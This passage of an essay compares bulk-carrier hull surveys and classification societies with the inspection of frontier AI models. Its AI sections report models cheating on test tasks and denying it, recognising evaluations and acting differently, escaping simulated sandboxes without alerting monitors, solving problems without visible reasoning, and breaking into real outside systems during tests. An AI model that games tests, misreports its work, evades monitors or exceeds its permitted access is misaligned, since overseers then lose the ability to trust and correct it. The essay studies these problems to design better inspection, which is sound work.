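The Code allows the renewal survey to start as early as the fourth annual survey. If the frame is measured then, the outcome could be different. The frame is still 10 mm thick and has used up only two thirds of its allowance, so it does not count as substantially corroded. The next survey that must include thorough measurements is the intermediate survey, in year seven at the earliest. By then the frame will have been too thin for a year.

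The faster rate leaves less room for error. An intermediate survey in year two would find the frame at 10 mm, again just above the threshold for substantial corrosion. The frame would cross that threshold three months later and reach the minimum thickness nine months after that. If nobody inspected it closely until year five, it would have lost 42 per cent of its steel.

The main protection against this is the surveyor's judgement. A frame that has lost 2 mm in two years is plainly "prone to rapid wastage", and a surveyor who compares the new reading with the old one can mark it as a suspect area, which the annual surveys would then have to include. Otherwise, each annual survey of a ship this old needs to cover only a quarter of the frames in the forward hold, and technicians measure them only if the surveyor thinks it necessary or finds extensive corrosion.

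The gap between the threshold and the minimum is 0.75 mm. A frame losing 0.5 mm a year crosses that gap in eighteen months, and one losing 1 mm a year crosses it in nine. Yearly measurements are certain to give a warning before the frame becomes too thin only if it loses no more than 0.75 mm a year. In the worst places on the ship that Lloyd's Register described, steel of this thickness could have gone from acceptable to too thin between two annual surveys.

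For ships built to IACS's Common Structural Rules, a shared set of design rules, corrosion instead counts as substantial once the steel is no more than half a millimetre above its minimum thickness, whatever the original thickness. With the same 9 mm minimum, the warning period would shrink to a year at the slower rate and six months at the faster.

### Repairs and records

If a part has lost more than its allowance and this affects the ship's strength or watertightness, the owner must repair it promptly and thoroughly, which the Code defines as a permanent repair completed during the survey and to the surveyor's satisfaction. If the port has no suitable yard, the flag state may let the ship sail directly to one, possibly after unloading the cargo or making temporary repairs. The owner must also deal with any other corrosion or defect that makes the ship unfit for service before the ship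 resumes trading.

The results go into a survey report file, which must stay on board for the life of the ship. It holds the reports of structural surveys, the thickness measurements, and an overall evaluation of the hull's condition endorsed by the flag state or classification society. The owner must also keep the ship's repair history, its cargo and ballast history, and the crew's reports of leaks and damage. Surveyors must check these papers before they start. If surveyors in two ports divide a survey, the first must give the second a list of what is already done.

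The file stays with the ship, so even a surveyor who has never seen the ship before can work out how fast its steel is thinning. This requires two thickness readings taken a few years apart, as the invented frame illustrates, because a single reading shows only how much steel is left.

### How the inspection points came about

Regulators had to decide which parts of a hull to inspect, since the choice was not obvious, and then make sure that surveyors could reach them.

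The choice of areas to inspect closely matches the record of losses. Nearly every requirement puts the forward hold first, and that hold often flooded in Japan's study. The annual survey concentrates on the lower third of the side frames and the brackets at their ends. Older ships that carry heavy cargoes and could sink if the forward hold flooded need an extra survey of that hold every year. Separate guidance covers measuring the bulkhead between the first and second holds, which must hold back water and ore if the forward hold floods. The Code also allows for new knowledge, because its "critical structural areas" include any place where calculations or the history of similar ships indicate a risk of cracking, buckling or corrosion.

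SOLAS regulation II-1/3-6 requires ships to have means of access for close-up surveys, and separate IMO technical provisions cover the permanent fittings. But IACS's *Report of the Correspondence Group* (2025) acknowledges that these fittings do not reach every area surveyors need to inspect and measure. Owners have to supply scaffolding, rafts or other equipment for the rest.

Regulators could similarly require AI developers to build models and keep records in ways that give inspectors access. But the shipping rules came after investigators had learned which parts of a hull fail, and a regulator without comparable knowledge of AI systems would have trouble deciding what inspectors need access to.

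### What a survey can miss

One problem is the size of the ship. A large bulk carrier's outer hull covers 54,000 square metres. A surveyor who spent ten seconds on each square metre would need 150 hours to see it all once, not counting the frames inside.

Surveyors therefore depend on samples for much of their work, and a sample is much more likely to reveal general corrosion, which affects many frames at once, than an isolated crack. Suppose a surveyor examines a random quarter of the frames in a hold. If only one frame has a crack, the surveyor will miss it 75 per cent of the time. If three have cracks, the chance of missing all of them is about 42 per cent (0.75³), and with ten it falls to about 6 per cent. Experienced surveyors do better than this because they know where to look, but isolated cracks are still much harder for them to find than general corrosion.

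Surveyors may also miss a crack at close range. The bracket that came off between South America and Japan had a smooth layer of rust over its crack. The cleaning rules should help, but they only require loose scale to be removed, and scale that still clings to the steel can look like sound metal. Surveyors can call for tests using ultrasound, X-rays, magnetic particles or a dye that seeps into cracks. The Code leaves this to their discretion, so they normally need some reason to suspect a crack before they test for one.

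Thickness readings can also miss local damage. The Code requires enough readings to represent the average condition of the steel, but a deep pit or a groove beside a weld can weaken a plate whose average thickness is acceptable. The 2019 revision added separate limits for pits, grooves and corroded edges on ships built to the Common Structural Rules.

Damage can also happen soon after the surveyor leaves. That same bracket failed within a single voyage, and a grab or bulldozer can bend a frame the next time the ship unloads. Between surveys, the system relies on the crew and owner to notice and report damage, so it works poorly where they accept damage as normal.

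A survey mostly compares a ship with its original condition, so it cannot correct a weak design standard such as the one for the *Derbyshire*'s hatch covers.

### Recent changes to coatings and remote inspection

IMO's *Resolution MSC.525(106)* (2022) made the coating rules stricter for surveys starting on or after 1 July 2024. Previously, surveyors had to examine a ballast tank every year if its coating was POOR and the owner did not renew it. Now they must do so if the coating is anything less than GOOD, except in double-bottom tanks, where the yearly examination is optional. On ships that are over twenty years old and at least 150 metres long, they must now also examine the empty spaces inside the double sides every year if the coating there is POOR.

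This gives owners a commercial reason to look after their paint. According to *How new rules and tools are reshaping bulk carrier safety and efficiency*, an article from DNV, a large classification society, a lower grade can lead to more inspections and delays and make a ship less attractive to charterers. The surveyor's judgement also comes under more pressure, because whether the owner faces an annual examination now depends on whether the surveyor finds "minor spot rusting" or "local breakdown".

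The amendment took about twenty months from adoption to entry into force. Under the SOLAS procedure, it would be accepted unless objections came from more than a third of the member governments, or from governments whose fleets made up at least half of the world's tonnage. The British government notice *MIN 709 (M) 2024 amendments to ESP Code* explains that the amendment then became law in the United Kingdom without new legislation, because British regulations refer to the current version of the Code.

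Permission to use drones took much longer. DNV has worked with them since 2015. IACS proposed adding remote inspection to the Code before 2021, in *Use of remote inspection techniques (RITs)*, and had to propose it again in *Allowing the use of remote inspection techniques (RIT)* (2024). The IMO adopted the change in May 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2028, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). AI testing methods would change many times in that time.

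Some flag states have already set their own conditions for remote inspection in ESP surveys. In Malta, the Merchant Shipping Directorate's *Technical Notice IRO. 7* requires that the technique be at least equivalent to the Code's means of access and that the surveyor on board be satisfied with the result.

LISCR's *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026), from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, stresses that the new IMO rules still require a surveyor to attend and that the reach of a hand remains the standard for close inspection. A drone, a crawling robot or a climber on ropes may carry the camera, provided that the inspection is as good as a traditional one. The accompanying guidelines, which are not mandatory, call for live video, certified operators and systems, and follow-up surveys to confirm the results. They also describe cases in which a surveyor must get close to the steel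 in person.

It is hard to establish that a picture is as good as being there. The draft that IACS submitted in October 2025 proposed testing each system on board before the survey, in the light, humidity and dirt of the hold. Operators would use a standard card to check image resolution, detail, contrast and colour. The delegations disagreed about the minimum resolution, with a slight preference for 1280 × 720 pixels over sharper alternatives. If such an image covers a strip of steel one metre wide, each pixel represents about 0.8 mm, so a hairline crack could easily fail to show up. The sharpest option under discussion, 3840 pixels wide, would reduce this to about 0.26 mm. Moving the camera closer also captures finer detail, but it then takes longer to cover the hold.

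Remote inspection can reach the top of a frame without scaffolding, and it keeps people out of dangerous spaces. Operators can also record the video so others can review what the surveyor saw. But a surveyor within reach of a frame can scrape at a patch of rust, which a camera cannot do.

The delegations also disagreed about whether to include software that uses AI to recognise defects in the images. Such software could help a surveyor who has been watching video of rusty steel for hours. But it would analyse only the camera's images, so a layer of scale that hides a crack from the surveyor would also hide it from the software.

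## What an inspector could examine in an AI model

Surveyors measure steel because its thickness at a given point changes only slowly, and because engineers know how thickness affects strength. Suppose two frames hold a long plate firmly along its edges while water presses on one side. The greatest bending stress in the plate is

σ = *ps*² / 2*t*²

where *p* is the pressure, *s* is the distance between the frames and *t* is the thickness. If corrosion removes a quarter of the thickness, the stress rises by 78 per cent (1 ÷ 0.75² = 1.78). A regulator who knows how much stress the steel can bear can work backwards to a minimum thickness, and any technician with a calibrated probe can check it.

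An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A frontier model may have a trillion of them. An inspector could read every weight exactly, which is more than a surveyor can do with steel. But no theory links particular weights to particular behaviour well enough for the inspector to know which ones to check or what values should cause concern.

A model's behavior also depends on its input, its tools, such as a web browser, and the software that gives it instructions and acts on its output. The same weights can be harmless in one setup and dangerous in another. A ship's safety also depends on its cargo and the weather, but naval architects can calculate much of their effect.

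The central objection to basing AI inspection on hull surveys is that no agreed internal measurement predicts how a model will behave in use, in the way that a thickness reading helps predict how a hull will behave under load. Inspectors would have to rely on other evidence. Stein and colleagues divide AI audits into audits of the model, the developer's security and the developer's governance. The model is the hardest of the three to inspect.

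### Tests of what a model can do

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs a task, such as finding a flaw in software or planning a laboratory procedure. The simplest evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. More realistic evaluations give the model tools and a long project, or compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

An inspector who sees a model complete a task knows that it can do it, but a failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with clearer instructions, more time or better scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The first AI trends report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that scaffolding was still a key factor in raising capabilities, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Testers therefore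 try to get the best performance they can out of a model, which is called elicitation. They also have to consider whether the model is underperforming deliberately. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, has sections on both.

Testers can also run out of difficult tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests. METR (2026) concluded that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement relied partly on trends from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. A ship surveyor mainly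 needs to know that the steel isn't too thin, so a thickness gauge that stopped at 20 millimetres would be good enough for most surveys. An inspector checking an AI model for a dangerous capability needs a test that can measure the upper limit of that capability.

A high score can also mislead. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave cybersecurity tasks to five frontier models and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. An inspector who looks only at the final score may therefore credit a model with a skill it never used, so the inspection has to cover how the model reached each answer.

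An inspector needs a pass mark to judge even a sound test result. Anthropic had teams of experts work on biology problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

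An AI regulator could require developers to state their pass marks before testing, just as a surveyor and owner go over the minimum thicknesses before measuring. Choosing 20 or 40 working days would still require a judgement about how much help is too much, but the developer would have to make it before seeing the result.

### Tests of how a model behaves

Behavioural tests, which developers often call alignment assessments, examine what a model does when it has a choice. A tester might give it a task that is easier to finish by breaking a rule, then see whether it breaks the rule. A model can be very capable and rarely misbehave, so an inspector would need to test both capability and behaviour.

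AISI combined the two in one experiment. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, running without its usual safeguards, refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The refusals could reassure an inspector only if the model would also refuse outside a test, and many models can now recognise when they are being tested.

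Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In another of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Hull surveys have never had to deal with anything like this, because the thickness of a ship's steel does not depend on whether a surveyor is present.

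The 96 per cent figure measures how often the model considered the possibility that it was in a test. It does not measure how often the model concluded that it was, or behaved differently as a result, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the result tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work and a single type of environment.

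In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which the model ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Here, by contrast, all six models behaved less safely in the tests than in real use, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A false description of the objective moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

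The two findings may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective. If so, inspectors should worry less about whether a model recognises a test and more about whether it can infer the test's purpose. They would also need to compare their results with evidence from real use, most of which only the developer has.

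Inspectors can give more weight to bad behaviour than to good. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, their study of the July 2026 incident, that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the model might behave differently elsewhere. Such an inspection could therefore justify refusing a certificate more easily than granting one.

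### How many clean tests would be enough

Even if a model never recognised a test, the inspector could only try a sample of situations. Suppose it fails at random with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

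(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The last column of the table shows how many times a day a model would fail at that rate if people used it ten million times a day.

| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day |
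|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

Even if a model passed all 38 tests, the number METR ran on Mythos 5, an inspector could not rule out a failure rate of 7 per cent. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, so the inspector would need around 474,000 tests to bring it down to one in 100,000.

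The computing may be affordable. If each test took an hour, a thousand copies of the model could finish 300,000 in twelve and a half days. Writing that many different scenarios and judging the results would be much harder. Running one scenario 300,000 times with small changes of wording wouldn't be enough, because the formula works only if each test is drawn independently from the situations in which people will use the model.

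The bound applies only to those situations. An inspector who tests a model on office work learns almost nothing about how often it fails when it controls a chemical plant. A surveyor has an easier job because a hold has a fixed number of frames, whereas nobody can list every input a model might receive.

Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse. As an extreme case, suppose a model considered that it might be in a test in 96 per cent of runs, and behaved differently whenever it did. Only 12,000 of the 300,000 tests would then show its normal behaviour, and the upper bound would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but a count of clean tests could not rule it out.

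The calculation is also no help against an attacker, who will look for the rare input that works and then use it repeatedly.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. They usually study activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes a particular input. The closest equivalent in a ship is a reading from a strain gauge, which measures how far the steel stretches under a load. The reading can show that something is wrong now, but predicting what will happen under a different load requires more knowledge.

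Anthropic already uses these tools in its safety assessments. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews a transcript, and another model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. An inspector would need that information to know how far to discount the other tests.

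Inspectors increasingly need evidence from inside a model because its written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches an answer. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

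Interpretability cannot yet fill the gap. Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain models completely by breaking them down into components that people could understand. In December 2026 the team announced that it had moved towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports progress in translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "ambitious reverse-engineering".

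These decisions make it unlikely that inspectors will soon have a complete structural drawing of a model, but they may not need one. A doctor can use a blood test that reliably predicts a disease without knowing everything about how the disease works. Before inspectors could use an interpretability tool in the same way, somebody would have to show that it gives the right answer on models its designers had never seen. Researchers could train some models with a hidden fault and others without, then ask inspectors to tell them apart using the tool.

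### Training data and logs

An inspector could examine the training data to see what a model had the opportunity to learn. They could search it for instructions on making pathogens, or for answers to a benchmark, whose presence would make the model's score on that benchmark meaningless. But a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read a data set of ten trillion words. Removing a dangerous document also doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the knowledge, because it may be able to work out the same information from harmless sources.

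Records of the training process may be more useful than the training data, because they show which behaviour the developer rewarded and what went wrong during training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this kind of evidence to argue that the company's training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden and widespread misalignment. A surveyor would hesitate to sign a certificate with only that much confidence, but Anthropic also relies on other evidence.

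Logs record what a model did in tests and in use. They are probably the closest thing to a ship's survey file, because an inspector can return to them when a new question comes up. For example, in 2026 Anthropic searched the transcripts of past cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which Claude might have had internet access, and found that Claude models had broken into real outside systems. A configuration error had given the evaluations internet access they should not have had.

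Anthropic first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

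The fourth incident came to light seven months late, and only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. At one minute each, reviewing all 9.2 million transcripts by hand would have taken about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic therefore had one of its models check the transcripts of its other models, which might share its blind spots. An outside inspector could at least reread a random sample and test the automated review by inserting transcripts of known incidents.

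### Safeguards and the security of the weights

Safeguards are the protections around a model, including software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. Testers measure them by trying to get past them, a practice called red-teaming. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way around every system's safeguards.

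The number of hours a successful attack takes is one of the more promising measurements for an inspector, because a regulator could set a minimum. But it depends on who is attacking, and it drops to almost nothing once someone publishes the method. Automation could make the measurement more consistent. Anthropic set out to build a system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it had offered rewards, and tested it on the software that screens for biological weapons content. It marked the goal as complete in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. An inspector could run a system like this on every new model, much as technicians use the same ultrasonic method on every ship.

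All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's screening software, so inspectors would also need to examine who has access to the weights and whether attackers could steal them. Other industries have had security audits for years. An inspector can check access lists and hire people to attempt a break-in. A good result suggests that theft is less likely, but it doesn't show whether the model itself is dangerous.

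### The developer's organization

Some of the risk comes from the company that develops the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model could pass every test while staff use a different version internally with weaker controls, or while managers ignore warnings from their safety team. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models, read internal records and interview staff.

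Organizations are easier to inspect than a model's weights, because auditors have long experience of checking whether a company follows its own procedures. But good procedures may not produce a safe model. The *Derbyshire* sank even though it was well managed and its hatch covers met the rules.

An inspector could also examine the developer's argument that its model is safe, as METR did with part of Anthropic's *Risk Report*. To show that hidden and widespread misalignment is "very unlikely", Anthropic combines four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each supports at most "unlikely" on its own. Combining them is reasonable if they are unlikely to fail together, but some of them might. If models behave better when they recognise a test, this could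 affect both the latest results and the good record of earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If an inspector certifies a model as safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, that finding may not apply to its successor.

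### When an inspection goes out of date

Bulk carriers corrode at a rate that surveyors can estimate, so the ESP can schedule surveys at fixed intervals. AI models don't wear out, but developers change and replace them quickly. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and then 5.2. All three versions would have fallen between two annual surveys of a ship.

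The same model can also change in use. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples, alters the weights and may weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A new tool can let a model carry out instructions that it could previously only write. Even if nothing changes, researchers may find a better way to elicit the model's abilities, which would show that the original evaluation understated them.

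Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, add reviews after major changes, and automatically monitor things that change every day. The following table applies that approach to a certificate for a single model. The details are a suggestion and do not come from their paper.

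| Event | What may no longer hold | What inspectors could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Any finding about the model | All capability and behavioural tests |
| A customer fine-tunes it | Findings about refusals and behaviour | Safeguard tests and a sample of behavioural tests |
| It gains tools, or software that lets it work alone for longer | The estimate of what it can do | Capability tests with the new tools |
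| The developer loosens or removes a safeguard | The measured resistance to misuse | Red-teaming |
| Researchers find a better elicitation method | The estimate of what it can do | Capability tests with the new method |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs | Findings about that behaviour | A search of the logs and a replay of the incident |
| A year passes | Findings about security and governance | A review of the organization |

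Developers adjust their software constantly, so requiring a full inspection after every change would be unworkable. Deciding which changes need one is difficult. A regulator could let developers make minor changes without permission if they ran an agreed set of automatic tests each time and reported any result outside a set range. The tests would catch changes that affected the tested behaviour but could miss others.

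An incident should also prompt checks on similar models, just as a crack in one ship prompts checks on its sister ships. An inspector who examined only Mythos 5 would have missed the similar, though less pronounced, behaviour that Järviniemi and colleagues found in other companies' models.

### Requiring developers to make models inspectable

The best reply to the central objection is that regulators can require developers to make their models easier to inspect, just as the rules on access and records made ships easier to inspect. A law could require AI developers to keep checkpoints and logs, give evaluators proper access, and attach an identifier to each certified model.

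Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save at different stages of training. An inspector could use them to find out when a behaviour first appeared, or to run a new test on an old model. METR, for example, compared Mythos 5 with an early checkpoint of a previous model. Storage cost is a poor reason to delete them. At two bytes per weight, a hundred checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights would take up 200 terabytes, which is very little for a company that runs large data centres. Keeping checkpoints would, however, give thieves more copies to steal.

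METR tested Mythos 5 through the same kind of remote connection that software developers use, and said it would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic to be more confident in its assessment. Its later review of the *Risk Report* relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. A law could require developers to let inspectors examine a model's internal activity, read its training records and interview staff, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

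A certificate could identify the model it covers by a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the full set of weights. Changing a single weight would almost certainly change the hash. A surveyor has no equally exact way to confirm that a ship's steel is the same as last year. But a customer who uses the model over the internet can't see the weights, so an inspector would have to check the hash on the developer's own machines.

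The weights also don't fully identify what people are using. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A certificate based on the weights alone would be the same for both, even though Mythos would give much more help to someone planning an attack. The certificate should also record the safeguards, standing instructions and tools in place during the inspection.

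These requirements would make inspections repeatable and prevent a developer from testing one model and releasing another. They would not specify what inspectors should look for inside the model, or how a reading should affect the decision to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organizationally out of reach for now, and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In the meantime, AI systems may become harder to audit before deployment, a risk that *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assesses using 25 interviews with experts.

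Ship surveys offer a partial answer. Surveyors use the grade of a ship's paint to help decide how much of the steel to examine, although the grade gives no exact information about the ship's strength. AI inspectors could use an imperfect internal measurement in the same way. If it suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a model's choices in 43 per cent of transcripts, they could order more tests in realistic settings and ask for more evidence from actual use. If the figure were 5 per cent, they could order fewer tests. They would need evidence that higher figures tend to go with less reliable test results, but not a complete theory of the model.

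This would work only while the measurement still reflected the property it was meant to measure. An owner who repaints a ballast tank to get a better grade also protects the steel, but a developer who trains a model to get a better score may raise the score without improving that property. Inspectors would therefore have to keep some of their measurements secret and replace them when developers learned what they were.

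## Who inspects and who pays

Secret tests achieve little if a developer can choose a more lenient tester. Shipping has a similar problem, because the owner of a ship chooses and pays the society that inspects it. Originally, insurers paid for the inspections.

### The insurers' register

In eighteenth-century London, an underwriter setting the premium for a voyage had to inspect the ship or trust second-hand information. In 1760 a group at Lloyd's coffee house, where insurers and merchants exchanged shipping news, founded a society to collect facts about ships in one book. Its surveyors graded each ship's hull with a vowel, from A down to U, and its equipment with a number from 1 to 4. The expression "A1" comes from this scheme, according to the University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*.

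Underwriters subscribed to the book and held nearly all the seats on the society's committee. Subscribers who showed their copy to an outsider faced a fine. Shipowners resented this, and they gained a specific grievance in 1797, when the society ruled that a ship built in London could keep the top grade for thirteen years but an identical ship from another British port for only eight. The shipowners started a rival register in 1799.

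Competition did not improve the ratings. Critics complained that standards varied from port to port and that both registers supervised their surveyors badly. Their combined subscribers fell from 358 in 1800 to 238 in 1833, by which time both registers were short of money. The University of Oxford case study concludes that the rivalry made classification less accurate, although the fall in subscribers is better evidence of lost trust than of lower accuracy. The registers merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register, under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new book had 721 subscribers in its first year.

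The merged society paid its port surveyors £150 to £200 a year, at least three times what a skilled city worker earned. Surveyors could not invest in ships they inspected, and the society often moved them between ports so that they would not get too close to local shipbuilders.

The society also wrote rules for building ships. Ships that followed them needed fewer inspections and cost less to insure. The society listed ships built without a surveyor's approval in the register as "experimental", which worried insurers. It issued 271 certificates in 1837 and 1,206 in 1842. Its caution could hold builders back. In 1863 it refused to class a steel ship because its surveyors thought the metal was brittle, and it did not start classing steel hulls until 1867.

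### From the owner's request to the certificate

When an owner orders a new bulk carrier, the owner and the shipyard choose a classification society and sign a contract with it. A US National Academies study on offshore drilling describes the next steps. The society's engineers check the drawings against its rules, and its surveyors visit the yard during construction and the factories that make key components. If everything complies, the society issues a classification certificate, and its surveyors keep returning for as long as the ship stays in class.

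Shipowners cannot skip classification, because SOLAS requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a classification society that the flag state recognises. The flag state usually authorises the same society to certify the treaty's other requirements, including those on lifeboats and fire safety. A surveyor may therefore board a ship for both the owner, under a private contract, and the government, under a public one.

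A ship can hold a valid certificate and still have known defects. A classification society can impose a "condition of class", which lets the ship keep trading while the owner arranges repairs. IACS's *The Respective Roles of Classification Societies and Vetting Agencies* presents this as a way to schedule maintenance safely. This is sensible for a worn part that will last another year, but it also lets the owner bargain over the terms.

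Classification societies record the damage their surveyors find and use the records to revise their rules. An AI inspector who worked for several developers could build a similar record, which no developer could do alone.

### The owner's choice of inspector

The underwriters who subscribed to the first register would lose money if it overrated a ship, whereas an owner who pays for a survey today mainly wants the certificate. A classification society that insists on an expensive repair risks losing the ship's fees to a competitor, possibly for the rest of the ship's life. This makes it hard to accept the National Academies' statement that societies "have no conflict of interest with the parties that they serve". Okere (2007) records in *The Contemporary Perception of Classification Societies from a Legal Perspective* that some maritime states wanted societies to keep to a single role to dispel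 any suspicion of a conflict.

The *Nicholas H* shows the pressure a surveyor can face. In 1986 the ship anchored off Puerto Rico with a crack in its hull. A surveyor from the Japanese society ClassNK first recommended permanent repairs, which would have required dry-docking. After the owner objected, the surveyor accepted temporary repairs. The welds cracked soon after the ship sailed, and it sank with its cargo about a week later.

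### Rules against shopping for a lenient society

Regulators let shipowners continue to choose and pay the classification societies that inspect their ships, but tried to reduce what owners could gain by choosing a lenient one. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) sets common minimum requirements, so its members cannot compete by accepting thinner steel. In about 2013, its thirteen members classed more than 90 per cent of the tonnage in international trade. Common rules can also protect established firms. In 2009, after the European Commission raised competition concerns, IACS agreed to give outside societies a fairer route to membership and a part in its technical work.

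IACS's rules on transfer of class address owners who try to leave a strict society. The new society must get the ship's survey status from the old one, and the owner must deal with overdue surveys and repairs before the new society can issue its certificate. If the old society has demanded new side frames by March, the deadline should still apply after the ship changes societies. The rules cannot help if the old society never recorded the defect.

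The IMO's Code for Recognized Organizations, mandatory since 2015, covers the work that classification societies do on behalf of flag states. A flag state must check that a society is competent and impartial before authorising it, and must supervise it afterwards. A society may not design, build, own or maintain what it certifies. Surveyors must pass examinations, and IACS says its members review surveyors' performance every year.

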